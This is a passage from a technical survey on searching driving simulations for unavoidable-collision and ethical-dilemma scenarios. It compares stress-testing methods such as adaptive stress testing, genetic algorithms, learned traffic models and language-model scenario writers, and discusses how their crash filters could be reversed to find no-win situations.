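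A real car also has far more than three options because it can steer at any angle, so there will often be dozens of undominated actions that differ by a few centimetres. Testers would have to specify how different two actions must be before the choice between them is worth asking people to judge.

### Removing the dilemma by slowing down

At 40 km/h, the same car stops in 9.94 m, about 6 cm short of the pedestrian. Choosing the lower speed before the pedestrian appears means nobody has to choose between the pedestrian and the passenger. Raising the speed by 25%, from 40 to 50 km/h, lengthens the braking distance by 56%.

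The 6 cm margin also shows how abrupt the physical definition is. If the car took 0.21 seconds to react instead of 0.20, and only braked, it would touch the pedestrian at about 3 km/h. A test based on contact would classify this as a collision instead of a safe stop, though the risk to the pedestrian would hardly change.

Slowing down doesn't remove every dilemma. The car would have to be driving at less than 27 km/h to stop for somebody who steps out 5 m ahead, and at about 15 km/h for somebody 2 m ahead. People wouldn't want city traffic to slow to 15 km/h past every parked van, so they would have to decide how much delay to accept in exchange for safety. That is probably a more useful question than whether the car should hit the pedestrian or the truck, but people would never be asked it if the search only examined the last second before impact.

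### Every action breaks a rule

Some systems endanger values more often than physical safety, and their risks are hard to quantify. For these systems, testers can start from a list of rules and count a situation as no-win if every available action breaks at least one of them.

Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) describe a case of this kind in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. Researchers discover a security flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can repair the flaw, but Kohno, Acar and Loh stipulate that no attacker will ever exploit it. If the researchers publish the flaw, some patients may have the implant removed out of needless fear and lose its benefits. If they keep quiet, they deny patients information about their own bodies. Research ethics guidelines include both avoiding harm and respect for persons, but publishing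 goes against the first principle and silence goes against the second.

Whether this case counts as no-win depends on which duties are on the list. Someone who accepts only the duty to avoid harm would keep quiet and see no conflict. Kohno and colleagues wrote the case so that a moral theory based on consequences would give a different answer from one based on duties and rights, and they don't say which is right.

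Rules can also produce no-win situations that hardly matter. Suppose the pedestrian in the driving example stands slightly to the right and the oncoming lane is empty. The car could then steer left across a solid line without hurting anyone. But if its rules are "never hit a pedestrian" and "never cross a solid line", every action still breaks one. Ranking the rules would solve this case, but somebody would have to decide the ranking.

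Very strict rules make almost every situation no-win. Goodall adapts the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics to cars, so that a car may not injure anyone or allow anyone to come to harm. Taken literally, the law would forbid sudden braking, even to prevent a crash, because the passengers might suffer whiplash. A car that followed it might never leave the driveway, since entering traffic always carries some risk. A more tolerant rule, "expose nobody to a risk of τ or more", gives the same results as the risk-based test.

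A computer can check a long rulebook only if the rules are written in a formal language. For a language model, the list of possible actions must also include refusing. Each requirement creates its own difficulties.

### Who chooses the settings

All three definitions need a list of actions the car can take, and the choice of list can change the result. Goodall notes that at highway speeds, braking and swerving together often work better than braking alone, and that sometimes the best escape is to swerve and accelerate. A test that allows only braking will therefore class some collisions on fast roads as unavoidable when swerving could have prevented them. A test that lets the car leave the road may miss real no-win situations, because it could count driving onto a crowded pavement as an escape unless it also checks for pedestrians.

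The exceptions for collisions from behind are also a moral choice. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* and the benchmark by Theodoridis and colleagues both allow an emergency stop to count as successful even if the vehicle behind hits the car. This makes sense for determining fault, but it is less suitable for deciding whether the car had a good option, because a passenger's injuries are just as serious when the other driver is to blame. A search for dilemmas should also count harm to the people in the following vehicle.

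Whether a situation counts as having no good option also depends on how far ahead the test looks. The definition of an inevitable collision state has no time limit, while Yan and colleagues look two seconds ahead. A car might avoid a collision for those two seconds by moving into the next lane, where a faster truck hits it a second later. Looking further ahead would catch this, but Yan and colleagues assume that other drivers don't respond to the car, which becomes less believable with every extra second. The result also depends on when the scenario starts. In the pedestrian example, the car has no good option if the scenario starts when the pedestrian steps out, but it could slow down if the scenario started two seconds earlier.

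The threshold is the setting that most clearly involves a moral choice. Manufacturers have a reason to prefer a high threshold, because it leaves them fewer situations to explain. Pedestrians, who share the danger but not the benefit of the ride, may want a lower one. Regulators could set the threshold after hearing from both, but they would need examples of the situations it excludes, because a figure such as 1% means little to most people without them.

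Comparing the car with a competent driver doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to choose that driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) grades the collisions it generates as easy, medium or hard, according to how strongly a reference driver would have to brake. Easy ones need only comfortable braking, and hard ones come close to an emergency stop. These grades give testers more information than a yes or a no, but they depend on the reference driver chosen. A person who takes one second to react would hit the pedestrian 10 m ahead without braking, even at 40 km/h. By that standard the collision is unavoidable, although the automated car in the example would have stopped.

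Testers can keep these decisions open for longer by saving more than whether each situation had a good option. The search could also record the risk to every person from every action, along with the list of actions, the reaction time and the time horizon. Testers could then change the threshold in seconds, but they would have to rerun the simulation to add an action or an earlier starting point.

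## Searching driving simulations for dangerous situations

A definition of "no good option" is useful only with scenarios to apply it to, and ordinary simulated driving supplies very few. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle merged into its lane. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position and ran the scene 2,000 times, but saw no collisions in 26 hours of simulation. Random testing is good at exposing weak software, and it produced a crash in 40% of runs when a simple textbook driving model replaced the commercial software, but a careful company won't deploy software that weak.

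Search programs avoid this problem by using the result of each run to choose what to simulate next. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) groups scenario generators by whether their information comes from recorded traffic, feedback from the car under test, or rules and expert knowledge. Many newer tools combine these sources. Most of them vary some part of the scenario and guide the search with a measure of danger, such as time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. The situations they find depend largely on what they vary and what they measure.

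### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way for a system to fail. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe this search as a Markov decision process. In such a process, an agent acts and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Here the agent controls the car's surroundings, rather than the car as in most driving research, and it earns its reward by making the car fail.

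In one example, a car approaches a crosswalk at 40 km/h from 35 m away while a pedestrian starts to cross. At each time step, the search chooses how the pedestrian moves and how large the errors in the car's sensors are. The simulator then simulates the car's reaction and returns the probability of that movement and those errors, along with whether the car has hit the pedestrian. The search needs no other information, so testers can use it on software whose code they can't see.

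Write s for the state of the scene, a for the disturbance chosen at each step, and E for the set of states that count as failures. The search tries to

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

It learns to do this by trial and error, from a reward that takes one of three values at each step:

- 0 if the system has failed
- −α − βd if the run reaches its time limit without a failure
- log P(a) at every other step

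The constant α is large, often 10,000 or more, so a run without a crash almost always scores worse than a run with one. The distance d between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run guides the search before it has found any crashes. The logarithm term lowers the reward more for less probable disturbances. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the total reward for a crash is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances that led to it.

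Suppose one crash needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.5, and another needs three with probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. The first sequence has a probability of 12.5% and a score of about −2.1, while the second has a probability of 0.8% and a score of about −4.8, so the search correctly ranks the first higher.

The crosswalk studies replace the logarithm with a simpler penalty, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance is from the average. This changes the ranking slightly, because one disturbance of three standard deviations gets the same total penalty as three disturbances of one standard deviation each, although under a bell curve the single large one is about twenty times less likely. The search may therefore select a pedestrian's sudden lurch more often than it should.

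Monte Carlo tree search and reinforcement learning are two common kinds of solver. Tree search builds a tree whose branches are possible sequences of disturbances, simulates some of them to the end, and runs more of its later simulations on branches that scored well. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method outside driving, on ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The tree search had no access to the simulator's internal state, so it chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators instead of controlling pilots and sensors directly. It found several categories of near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards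 body RTCA accepted.

Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This limit holds only if the search has found the most likely failure. They warn that the search can return a failure that is likely but not the most likely, and that it needs accurate models of everybody in the scene.

### Crashes that were not the car's fault

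Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that searches using this reward to test cars kept returning crashes the car could not have avoided, and that most of these crashes were alike.

In one of their experiments, two cars approached a crosswalk in a single lane. The first was 20 m away at 40 km/h, and the second was 17 m behind it at 45 km/h. Two pedestrians began to cross slowly from opposite sides. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the first car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the second car. Their tree search returned 25 failures. In all 25, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

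This happens because the reward doesn't depend on who is to blame, and a pedestrian can reach a stationary car without doing anything very improbable. Once the search has found this solution, nothing in the reward directs it toward a different one.

To discourage repetition, Corso and colleagues changed the reward for a failure. Instead of zero, the search received a bonus for paths that differed from the failures it had already found. To compare two paths, they divided each into n segments, took the centre c of each segment, and averaged the distances between matching centres:

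D = (1/n) Σ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖

They then repeated the search with the same number of iterations.

| Type of failure | Standard reward | Bonus for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The two cars come too close together | 0 | 6 |

The other change dealt with blame. Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules under which nobody would collide if everybody obeyed. The rules define a safe distance and a proper response once that distance is gone. With the instant reactions assumed in the experiment, the safe distance behind another road user is

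d = v₁²/(2b) − v₂²/(2b)

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of whoever is in front, and b the braking rate, set at about 6.9 m/s². For a car travelling at 40 km/h towards somebody standing still, this comes to 9 m.

The modified search counted a crash as a failure only if the car had responded improperly in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. That fraction also replaced the distance d in the penalty for runs without a failure. (The printed formula subtracts it, which would discourage the search from provoking bad driving. The explanation beside it implies the opposite sign.)

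Corso and colleagues tested this change with one car and one pedestrian. They trained a neural network with each reward, drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each network, and examined the ones that ended in a collision. With the standard reward, most of the collisions were not the car's fault. Typically, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every run that ended in a collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors caused the car not to stop for a pedestrian in front of it.

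These improvements are useful, but the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures in the two-car experiment. The researchers tested the two changes separately, in different scenes and with different solvers, and left combining them for future work.

A search for no-win situations could keep the crashes that this work tried to remove, most simply by reversing the fault rule and accepting only collisions in which the car behaved properly throughout. It would also need one of the physical or risk-based tests, because a car can follow these rules and still have had a way to avoid the collision. When a pedestrian approaches from the side, for example, the rules may require only that the car doesn't move sideways. The car that the pedestrian walked into met this requirement by driving straight on, but it might have avoided the collision by stopping earlier.

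Even then, much of the material would pose no dilemma, and 25 versions of a pedestrian walking into a stopped car are no more useful than one. The same experiment could produce a real dilemma, though. If a pedestrian steps out late enough to force the first car into full braking, and the driver behind takes a second to react, the second car needs a gap of about 15 m to avoid hitting the first. It has perhaps 12 or 13 m between the bumpers. Full braking would protect the pedestrian but endanger the people in both cars. The standard reward does not favor this scene over the one with the stopped car.

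### Stress testing a commercial truck

Warner and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on the truck that had survived 2,000 random runs. As in those runs, the search could change only the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. After 1,000 training runs, the search caused a collision in 95% of 300 test runs.

They compared it with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). This method trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into new examples resembling its training data. DiFS starts with random sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them and repeats. It caused only nine collisions in 300 test runs, a rate of 3%. Random testing caused none in 2,000 runs, which suggests a rate below about 0.15%, so the DiFS rate was still at least twenty times as high.

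Computing was cheap in every case. At the researchers' assumed rate of $1.20 an hour for a cloud computer, training and testing cost about $17 for adaptive stress testing and $20 for DiFS, while the random runs that found nothing cost $31. These figures leave out the preliminary runs used to choose settings.

The crashes from adaptive stress testing all followed a similar pattern, much as in the crosswalk experiment, so its high success rate mostly shows that it could reliably produce one kind of crash. The crashes also depended on far less probable sensor errors than the DiFS crashes did. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most probable failure, but here it evidently settled on a less probable one.

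A good action almost certainly existed in all nine DiFS collisions, since the truck had handled the same manoeuvre safely in every random run. Warner and colleagues class four of the nine as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s², the most it can manage. But the required braking always rises steeply as a gap closes, and it passed the truck's limit on average only 0.23 seconds before impact. By the same measure, full braking slightly earlier would usually have been enough. To find no-win situations, a search has to vary what other road users do as well as what the car perceives.

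### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search is easier to set up. A genetic algorithm starts with random scenarios, simulates them, keeps those with the best scores, alters them slightly, and repeats.

Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, applied one to Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. A pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car, and the algorithm varied the pedestrian's path, the speeds, the colours of cars and clothing, the weather and the time of day. It tried to make this score as low as possible:

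E = D − J − 1000A

Here D is the sum of the car's distances from other road users over the run, J is the distance the car travelled, and A is the number of accidents. Subtracting J prevents the algorithm from favouring cars that barely move. Each simulation took about ten seconds, so the full budget of 200 took roughly half an hour. The algorithm found twice as many collisions as random testing with the same budget.

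Genetic algorithms also keep finding similar scenarios. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined AV-Fuzzer, an earlier genetic algorithm that scores scenarios by how close the vehicles come to colliding. Scenarios that nearly cause a crash score best, so their descendants soon take over the population. Less dangerous scenarios disappear, even if a few changes would have turned them into a different kind of crash.

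The remedy is to search for conflicts before collisions. A conflict occurs when two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. Each scenario lists a speed and a manoeuvre (going straight, changing to the left lane or changing to the right) for every second, for each vehicle except the tested car. The program first alters these lists to create as many conflicts with the tested car as possible. It then takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions, for example by making the vehicle in front brake harder just before the two paths meet.

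On a straight road with two other vehicles, this method found 310 collisions of 11 types, averaged over three runs of 1,600 simulations. AV-Fuzzer found 302 collisions, but of only 5 types. Without its conflict stage, this method found 7 types, so that stage accounts for much of the variety.

The method saves only collisions that the tested car caused. It also ignores any conflict in which another vehicle follows the tested car in the same lane, because the other driver would probably be to blame. A search for no-win situations would have to drop both restrictions. The conflict stage would still be useful, because a dilemma usually requires danger from more than one direction. The average scenario had 3 conflicts at the start of the search and 12 at the end, though they don't necessarily all happen at the same moment.

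### Learned traffic models

A generator can also learn from recorded traffic. STRIVE, for example, searches for crashes within a neural network's model of how vehicles normally move, so that the crashes it generates stay close to ordinary driving. Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, note that adversarial methods of this kind tend to favour certain types of crash and don't let the user choose the type.

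The researchers started with recorded drives in which nobody crashed. For each drive, they picked a moment and placed another vehicle so that it touched the recorded car at a chosen angle: about 0 degrees for a rear-end crash, 20 for a lane change, 90 for a crossing and 180 for a head-on crash. A planner then worked out a smooth path to that position, and the researchers discarded paths that left the road or hit somebody else. This produced 8,586 artificial collisions, which they used to train a neural network.

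The user specifies one of five collision types and how many seconds should pass before impact, from 4.5 to 9. The network predicts where the two vehicles will be when they touch and which nearby vehicle should be the attacker, and the planner fills in the path. The method produced a collision in 81% of cases, compared with 25% for a version of STRIVE adapted to take the same instructions. It did best on left turns across traffic, at 90%, and worst on lane changes, at 73%.

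A collision here means contact with a car whose path the network predicts, so it doesn't show whether a car that reacted to the danger could have avoided it. Many of these crashes are probably avoidable, because there are several seconds before impact. Control over crash types is still valuable, because somebody preparing cases for people to judge could ask for equal numbers of head-on, crossing and lane-change scenes instead of accepting whichever type the search produces most easily.

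### Tree search through city traffic

Most of these tools put two or three vehicles on a simple road. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) simulates whole streams of traffic on real street maps of four accident-prone areas in Hong Kong. The search controls one vehicle's steering and acceleration, and standard models of human driving control all the others, which react to it.

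They use Monte Carlo tree search. At each branching point, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q + C √(ln N / n)

Q is the action's estimated reward so far, N is how often the search has visited the branching point, n is how often it has tried this action there, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. Deeper in the tree, Li and colleagues subtract this term instead of adding it, so that the search chooses actions that have reliably done well.

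The reward includes a bonus for collisions, larger for new kinds, and penalties for harsh acceleration, sharp turns, drifting out of the lane and leaving too little time to react. Across 2,000 runs, the search caused a collision 85% of the time and found about 428 new collision paths per run, mostly by choosing hard braking. Without the penalties, those figures fell to 76% and 381. When the same vehicle followed a standard driving model, it never crashed.

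The search steered one vehicle into trouble among simulated human drivers, so these runs did not test an automated car. Testers could have their software drive one of the surrounding cars, perhaps the one behind the braking vehicle. On a crowded street that car may have traffic on both sides, so its choice between braking and swerving could affect several people. That makes this family promising for finding dilemmas, although nobody in the study looked for them.

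### Language models as scenario writers

*Teach-to-Crash* replaces the genetic algorithm with two language models. The smaller one writes scenarios in batches of ten. Each scenario sets the speeds of two other vehicles and their positions around the tested car, such as front left, for each of six ten-second stretches. If crashes stop becoming more frequent or happening sooner, the larger model reads the recent results and writes a line of advice, for example, to have one vehicle cut in while the other blocks the way out.

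With the tested car travelling at 60 mph, 91% of these scenarios ended in a collision. The figure was 78% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid of positions, and 52% for ChatScene, which turns written descriptions into scenarios without learning from the results. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, 162 compared with 128, but a few runs with unusually many collisions accounted for much of its lead.

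*Teach-to-Crash* links 77% of its collisions at this speed to scenarios written with the larger model's advice, but those made up 78% of the scenarios. They led to a collision 91% of the time, compared with 93% for scenarios written without advice. The comparison is slightly biased against the advice, which is given only when the search is stuck, but it provides no evidence that a second model was necessary. Both models were small versions of GPT-5, an older generation, so current models may do better.

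The method also found more distinct crashes, about 405 per run compared with 236 for PAFOT. The definition of "distinct" is loose, because two crashes count as distinct if a single vehicle was in a different position or 10 mph speed band during one of the six stretches.

A language model can also specify a scenario for other software to build. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, the model turns a plain description, such as a vehicle cutting in too closely, into a formal specification. A checker looks for errors and sends faulty drafts back for repair. Another program then makes the smallest change to existing traffic that satisfies the specification, working out the attacking vehicle's path first and the tested car's response afterwards. When the researchers let the tested car's safety rules affect the attacker's path too,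 the program moved the attacker out of the way, and the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%.

Those figures come from specifications for two common situations, cutting in and sudden braking. Specifications drafted by six language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, covered a wider range of situations and were much less reliable, leading to a valid scenario in 152 of 698 attempts (22%). When the models wrote optimisation code directly, they succeeded in 14% of attempts, but the difference is too uncertain to show which approach is better. In a separate test with one model, the system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the researchers could express with their data.

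The scenarios are hard enough to be useful. On one dataset, a learned driving program called Flow Planner failed in 17% of them, compared with 2% of the original scenes. The user can also set how hard a scenario forces the tested car to brake. Raising this setting increased the median braking required in sudden-braking scenes from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s². The hardest scene then required 4.0 m/s², just below the 4.5 m/s² limit that the researchers set for the car.

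Beyond that limit, the software rejects the scenario, because it accepts only scenarios with a safe response. Someone looking for no-win situations would want to examine the rejected scenarios, but would need to sort them, since the software also rejects scenarios for ordinary faults, such as an attacker that leaves the road.

### Choosing among the families

The studies' computing requirements are hard to compare. Some report computing time, others count simulations, and *Teach-to-Crash* leaves out the computation used by its language models. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* notes that sampling-based searches assume simulations take little computation, and that their users usually choose which features to vary without consulting crash records. A method that needs thousands of runs may be practical in a simple simulator but not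 in one that reproduces every camera image.

Evolutionary search looks like the most practical choice for a first search for no-win situations. It needs no training data, and you can change what it looks for by changing one formula. Language models could supply varied starting scenes. LeGEND already does something similar by turning accident reports into scenarios for a search to refine. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, LeGEND found 11 types of collision, while their own method, which started from random scenes, found 13. The benefit of good starting scenes is therefore still unproven.

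| Family | What it varies | What it optimises | Reported cost | Scenes it tends to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | Movements of other road users, sensor errors | Probability of the disturbances that lead to a failure | About $17 of computing for the truck, including training | The same few crashes repeated, often not the car's fault |
| Evolutionary search | Speeds and manoeuvres of other road users, sometimes weather and light | Closeness to a collision, or number of conflicts | About 5 simulations per collision on Apollo | Variations on its early successes, unless it also looks for conflicts |
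| Learned traffic models | Path of one attacking vehicle in recorded traffic | Match to a chosen crash type and time of impact | 8,586 artificial collisions as a dataset | Crashes of the requested type, many probably avoidable |
| Tree search over traffic flow | Steering and acceleration of one vehicle in a stream of traffic | New collisions, with penalties for unnatural driving | No computing cost given | Hard braking on crowded streets |
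| Language models writing scenarios | Positions and speeds of nearby vehicles | Frequent, early and varied crashes | Up to 450 simulations per run, plus unreported model costs | Highway crashes with two other vehicles |
| Language models writing specifications | Paths of the attacker and the tested car | Smallest change that meets the specification | Up to 998 recorded scenes per hour on one accelerator chip | Avoidable emergencies of a named type |

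## Steering the search towards situations with no safe action

A crash in a simulator shows that the car's software didn't find a safe action, but one may still have existed. To find no-win situations, a search program has to work out what else the car could have done in each scenario and favour those where even the best alternative goes badly.

### A search inside a search

The program needs an outer search that varies the surroundings, as the methods in the previous section do, and an inner search that varies the car's actions. For every scenario the outer search proposes, the inner search looks for the safest thing the car could do. Write P(x) for the probability of scenario x and R_i(a, x) for the risk to person i if the car takes action a. The outer search then tries to

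maximise P(x) subject to min_a max_i R_i(a, x) ≥ τ

The first half is the aim of adaptive stress testing, and the condition is the earlier risk test with threshold τ. An action here means a whole manoeuvre lasting several seconds. In pseudocode, the procedure looks like this:

```
repeat for N scenarios:
    propose a scenario x
    simulate x with the car's own software
    lowest = highest risk to any person in that run
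    if lowest >= threshold:
        repeat for up to M other actions a:
            simulate x with the car taking action a
            save the risk to each person
            lowest = min(lowest, highest risk to any person)
            if lowest < threshold: stop trying actions
    if lowest >= threshold: save x as a possible no-win situation
    report lowest to the outer search
```

Trying every action in every scenario would take N × M simulations. With 1,600 scenarios, 50 actions and ten seconds per simulation, that is 80,000 simulations, or about nine days on one computer. The pseudocode runs the car's own software first and tries the 50 actions only if the car crashes, because a safe run already proves that a good action exists. If 300 of the 1,600 scenarios end in a crash, the total is at most 1,600 + 300 × 50 = 16,600 simulations, which takes about two days.

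Stopping the inner search at the first good action saves more time but gives the outer search poor guidance, because the result shows that the scenario had a way out but not how narrow it was. Testers could let the inner search continue for scenarios that look promising.

Estimating risk can take many simulations, because each one gives a single outcome and testers need about 300 runs without harm to be 95% confident that a risk is below 1%. Testers can reduce the number of runs by using injury statistics to convert each simulated impact speed into a probability of death, but this still leaves out the uncertainty about what other people will do.

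### Generators that already look for a way out

Several scenario generators already contain an inner search or a substitute for one. Their designers use it to get rid of no-win scenes.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, a method that searches for crashes within a learned model of traffic. STRIVE starts with eight seconds of recorded driving, keeps the first two and changes the other six. The traffic model represents each vehicle's movements as a short list of numbers, and an optimiser adjusts those numbers to make some vehicle hit the tested car. The optimiser penalises movements that are improbable under the model, but it relaxes the penalty for the vehicle closest to a collision, because the recorded traffic contains no crashes to learn from. The search takes six to seven minutes for a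 scene with ten vehicles.

A further optimisation keeps the other vehicles on their new paths and adjusts the tested car's numbers to avoid the collision. If it fails, the researchers discard the scene because they consider it uninformative for anyone trying to improve the software. Their example is a car squeezed by several others.

The researchers tested STRIVE on a car that replayed its recorded path and on one with a rule-based planner. It caused a collision in 44% of scenes with the replay car and 27% with the planner car. The further optimisation found a way to avoid 82% and 87% of those collisions, respectively. That leaves about 8% and 4% of all scenes with a collision and no known escape. Since the researchers started with fewer than 500 scenes, they would have discarded fewer than 40 for the replay car and fewer than 20 for the planner car.

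FREA and SaFeR replace the inner search with a neural network that estimates the feasible region. The idea comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can still reach or avoid. The network estimates

V(s) = min_π max_t h(s_t)

where π is a way of driving and h is −1 while the car keeps a small minimum distance from other vehicles and a large positive number when it doesn't. V is therefore negative if some way of driving keeps the car clear throughout, and positive if none does. The researchers behind each tool trained their network on 300,000 simulated interactions. After that, checking a state takes almost no computing.

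*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses this network to restrain attacking vehicles. While the tested car is inside the feasible region, an attacker gets its usual reward for heading towards a point on the car's route. If the car leaves the region or is about to, the attacker is rewarded instead for letting it back in. This reduced the collision rate from 37.5% to 5% at the junctions of one simulated town.

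In Cui, Liang and colleagues' *SaFeR* (2026), the attacking vehicle chooses its next move twice a second, from the 20 moves that are most probable under a model of human driving. Each move gets a score L, and the attacker takes the move with the lowest one:

- L = d if V ≤ 0
- L = V + 50 if V > 0

Here d is the distance between the two vehicles after the move. The attacker gets as close as it can, but the added 50 makes any move that leaves the car a way out preferable to any move that doesn't.

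*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula instead of a network. The formula compares the gap between two vehicles with the distance they need to stop, and allows for how far the car could move sideways before contact. Suppose two cars approach each other, each at 50 km/h, and can brake at 8 m/s². They need about 24 m to stop, so if they are 20 m apart, braking won't be enough. But they won't touch for 0.72 seconds, and with the same acceleration sideways a car can move about 2 m in that time, so steering might work. The formula turns such shortfalls into a score σ, and a negative score is supposed to mean that no combination of braking and steering would prevent a collision. An attacker learns to endanger the car while σ is high enough, and to back off when it isn't.

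ScenePilot searches for scenes that a car could physically survive but that the tested software can't handle. These scenes are failures in the sense used here, and a training experiment supports that. When Ruan and colleagues trained driving software on them, its collision rate on unfamiliar routes fell from 85% to 7%. Training couldn't have lowered the rate that much if most of the test crashes had been physically unavoidable.

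### Reversing the filter

The no-win scenes are on the other side of the boundary that these tools calculate. None of the four papers reports a search for them, so any account of what one would find is an inference.

The easiest change would be to keep the scenes that STRIVE discards, which would take no extra computing. A stronger one would be to reverse the reward, for example by applying SaFeR's penalty of 50 to the moves that leave the car a way out. Cui and colleagues removed the penalty, without reversing it, to see what it contributed. The collision rate rose from 76% to 83%, and the share of scenes that a driving program called DiffusionPlanner could get through fell from 87% to 53%. Scenes that at least this program can't get through are evidently easy to produce without the penalty, and reversing it would probably produce more.

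A search that rewarded every moment with no safe action would mostly collect ordinary crashes. Just before any impact, no manoeuvre can help, even if the car could easily have avoided the crash earlier. For this reason, Ruan and colleagues ignore the last 0.8 seconds before a collision when they count moments in which a crash is physically unavoidable. Testers should therefore require that the car had no safe action from the moment it could first have noticed the danger.

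Reversing these filters would miss many scenes in which the car can protect its passengers only by endangering somebody else, which are exactly what a search for dilemmas should find. SaFeR's function h measures only the distance to the attacking vehicle, so if the car can avoid the attacker by running over a cyclist, V counts that as a way out. ScenePilot's score also compares the tested car with one attacker. The network in FREA learned from the distances to all nearby vehicles, but the researchers use it to assess each attacker separately. The reversed filters would instead return scenes in which the car can't avoid the attacker at all and often has no choice to make.

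STRIVE looks like the best starting point, because its second optimisation takes the whole scene into account. But it includes only cars and trucks, so testers would have to add pedestrians and cyclists. They would also have to keep its traffic model, because a search for scenes with no safe action will tend to produce reckless attackers. When Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler generator without that model, the simpler generator's attackers accelerated about twice as hard, and 27% of its collisions had no known way out, compared with 17% for STRIVE.

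### Attempts to search for dilemmas directly

The closest published proposal is by Reuel, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *Using Adaptive Stress Testing to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*. The slides for it, *Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, begin with a set of ethical rules, such as "don't harm humans". An action is unethical if it violates a rule, and the system faces a dilemma if every action violates at least one. The researchers then make this dilemma the failure event in adaptive stress testing, so that the search looks for the most likely paths leading to it. (By the narrower definition used here, some of these situations would only be no-win, because one action might be clearly better than the rest.)

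This is the nested search with rules in place of risks. The slides contain an idea for a toy simulator but no results, so they don't show whether the search would find anything useful. They list three obstacles: suitable simulators may not exist, somebody has to write precise rules for each context, and the method ignores the later effects of an immediate decision.

The inner search takes very little computation if it ignores later effects, because a program can compare each action with the rules without simulating what follows. But the result is less reliable. Braking hard violates no rule at that moment, even if the truck behind will hit the car two seconds later. The search would count braking as a good option and miss the dilemma. For cars, the inner search needs to simulate at least the next few seconds.

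Benabbou, Lourdeaux and Lenne (2018), in *Un modèle de génération de dilemmes de prohibition et d'obligation*, generate dilemmas to train people, including drivers, in virtual reality. Most simulated dilemmas have a fixed script, such as a military one in which a lieutenant on the way to help a platoon must decide whether to stop for a badly injured boy. The researchers wanted more variety than people could write by hand, and they wanted trainees to move freely instead of picking an answer from a dialogue box.

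They distinguish two forms of dilemma. In an obligation dilemma, a person ought to do both a₁ and a₂ but can't:

- not doing a₁ has bad consequences
- not doing a₂ has bad consequences
- the person can do either one, but not both

In a prohibition dilemma, both actions are wrong, but so is doing neither:

- doing a₁ has bad consequences
- doing a₂ has bad consequences
- doing neither has bad consequences

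A driver at a red light with an ambulance behind them might face an obligation dilemma, since making way could mean crossing the stop line. Goodall's bus on the bridge is closer to a prohibition dilemma. Bad consequences can be injuries or damage, violations of rules or moral values, or lost points, such as those on a driving licence.

The generator finds these situations by reasoning over expert-written descriptions of the objects in the world, the tasks people perform and the causes of accidents, rather than by simulating thousands of car crashes. A planner then works out how to steer the simulation into the chosen situation while the trainee is driving. *Dynamic generation of dilemmas in virtual learning environments for non-technical skills training* outlines the same approach using the descriptions of tasks and accident causes.

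Benabbou and colleagues' proof of concept for driving suggests that software can assemble a dilemma from general knowledge, but it doesn't test how many dilemmas the method would find or miss. The definitions also mention only two actions, and the researchers interpret "doing neither" as not choosing. A third action, such as braking gently and sounding the horn, could therefore solve the problem without the software detecting it. Combining the generator with simulation may work better than using either alone. The generator could propose situations in which several duties conflict, and a simulation could then try hundreds of manoeuvres to see whether any resolves the conflict.

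### False dilemmas

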